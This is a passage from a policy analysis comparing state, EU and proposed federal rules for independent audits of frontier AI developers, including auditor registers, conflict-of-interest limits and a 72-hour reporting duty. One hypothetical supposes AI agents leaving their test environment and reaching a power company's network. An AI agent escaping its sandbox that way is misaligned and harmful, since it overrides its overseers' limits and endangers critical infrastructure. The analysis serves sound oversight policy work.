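CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the stricter one. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can audit an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law. A registered auditor may not check its own work, so Goodfire, for instance, could not audit a monitoring system that it had materially helped OpenAI to develop. The auditor also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. The people doing the audit may not discuss a job with the company until they finish. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them start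 negotiating immediately.

The auditor's report must list any material gaps in its evidence or access. It must also cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Officials can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

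The other law, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Of the state laws, this one deals most directly with the quality of tests, because applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The organizations may accept payment at market rates from a company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

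No company has to use such an organisation, and designation is not a state endorsement of any model. The final law omits the 2025 version's protection from injury claims. A court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a June version that would have created a state commission on AI safety standards, but the final law does not include the commission.

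Illinois therefore requires audits but has no register of auditors. California will have a register, but no duty to audit. Under AB 1405, registered auditors must list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that a developer could use an unregistered auditor for its Illinois audit.

New York's amended RAISE Act, like the Illinois law, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the compulsory audit among the features that Illinois added, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's act with rules that mostly make developers assess and disclose their own risks. State officials can enforce the act, but it does not require an outside evaluator to check the disclosures first.

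The European Union's code of practice comes closest to an outside check on a particular model. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early. Because the developer runs the search and chooses the evaluator, a reluctant company has some room to avoid a rigorous outside test. The evaluators contribute evidence, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

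Each signatory of September's voluntary White House accord hires its own outside auditor. Without a common testing method, two companies could both announce successful audits even though their auditors examined quite different things. Because the accord emphasizes internal controls, auditors will probably check mainly whether the company has working procedures.

| Rule | Follows its own rules? | Quality of its tests? | Safety of a particular release? |
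|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Yes | Only indirectly, through the ban on misleading statements | No |
| California AB 1405 (law, register from 2029) | Yes, if within the audit's scope | Only if within the audit's scope | No |
| California SB 813 (law, criteria due by 2028) | Possible | Yes, if a company hires a designated organisation | Possible, but without any power over release |
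| New York RAISE Act (law) | No compulsory outside audit | No compulsory outside audit | No compulsory outside audit |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Not the external evaluators' main task | Partly, by adding independent tests | The closest of these rules, though the developer decides |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Probably, through internal controls | No common method | No |

### Two federal proposals

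According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft federal bill would require each large developer and its models to undergo regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluators would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours.

This could matter a great deal to an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. Suppose an auditor in Illinois discovers that a developer's agents can leave their test environment and reach a power company's network. Under the state's audit rules, the auditor's findings go to the developer. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but it could argue that nothing reportable has happened yet. Under Anthropic's draft, the auditor itself would have to tell the government if the danger was serious and imminent enough.

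It is unclear how often evaluators would report under this duty. The government could seek to block a model only over a mass-casualty or billion-dollar risk, and Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has caused harm on that scale. If the same threshold applied to reporting, the duty might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator would also have to report its own client based on a judgement that might be wrong, so the law would need to protect evaluators who make honest mistakes.

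Baker Botts does not mention who would choose or pay the evaluators. If the developer did both, the 72-hour rule would help with sudden dangers but not with an evaluator that softens its routine reports to keep a client. The draft might also override Illinois's audit rule. Khan's warning about OpenAI's blueprint applies here too. If Congress cancels state rules before the federal system works, there may be a period with neither. Anthropic would be among the companies under review, which is a reason for Congress to examine these details closely.

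The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to assign evaluators without using developers' money. It aims to fix a weakness in Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agencies can catch an error. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate some of its federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE.

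The agreements restrict the centres' outside work, so the centres do not depend on the developers whose models they would assess. The centres already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, which would help with classified tests. Government agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres are already under contract.

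The added time matters because an outside centre would have to fit its work into the order's 30-day limit. It would also have to compete with developers' salaries to hire staff who understand frontier models.

The proposal protects the centres' independence from companies better than their independence from the government. The centres would rely on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre could contradict OpenAI or Anthropic with little risk to itself, but it might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the NSA had set the wrong threshold. Congress could reduce that pressure by setting the assessment budget separately and requiring each centre to send its findings to a congressional committee as well as to the NSA.
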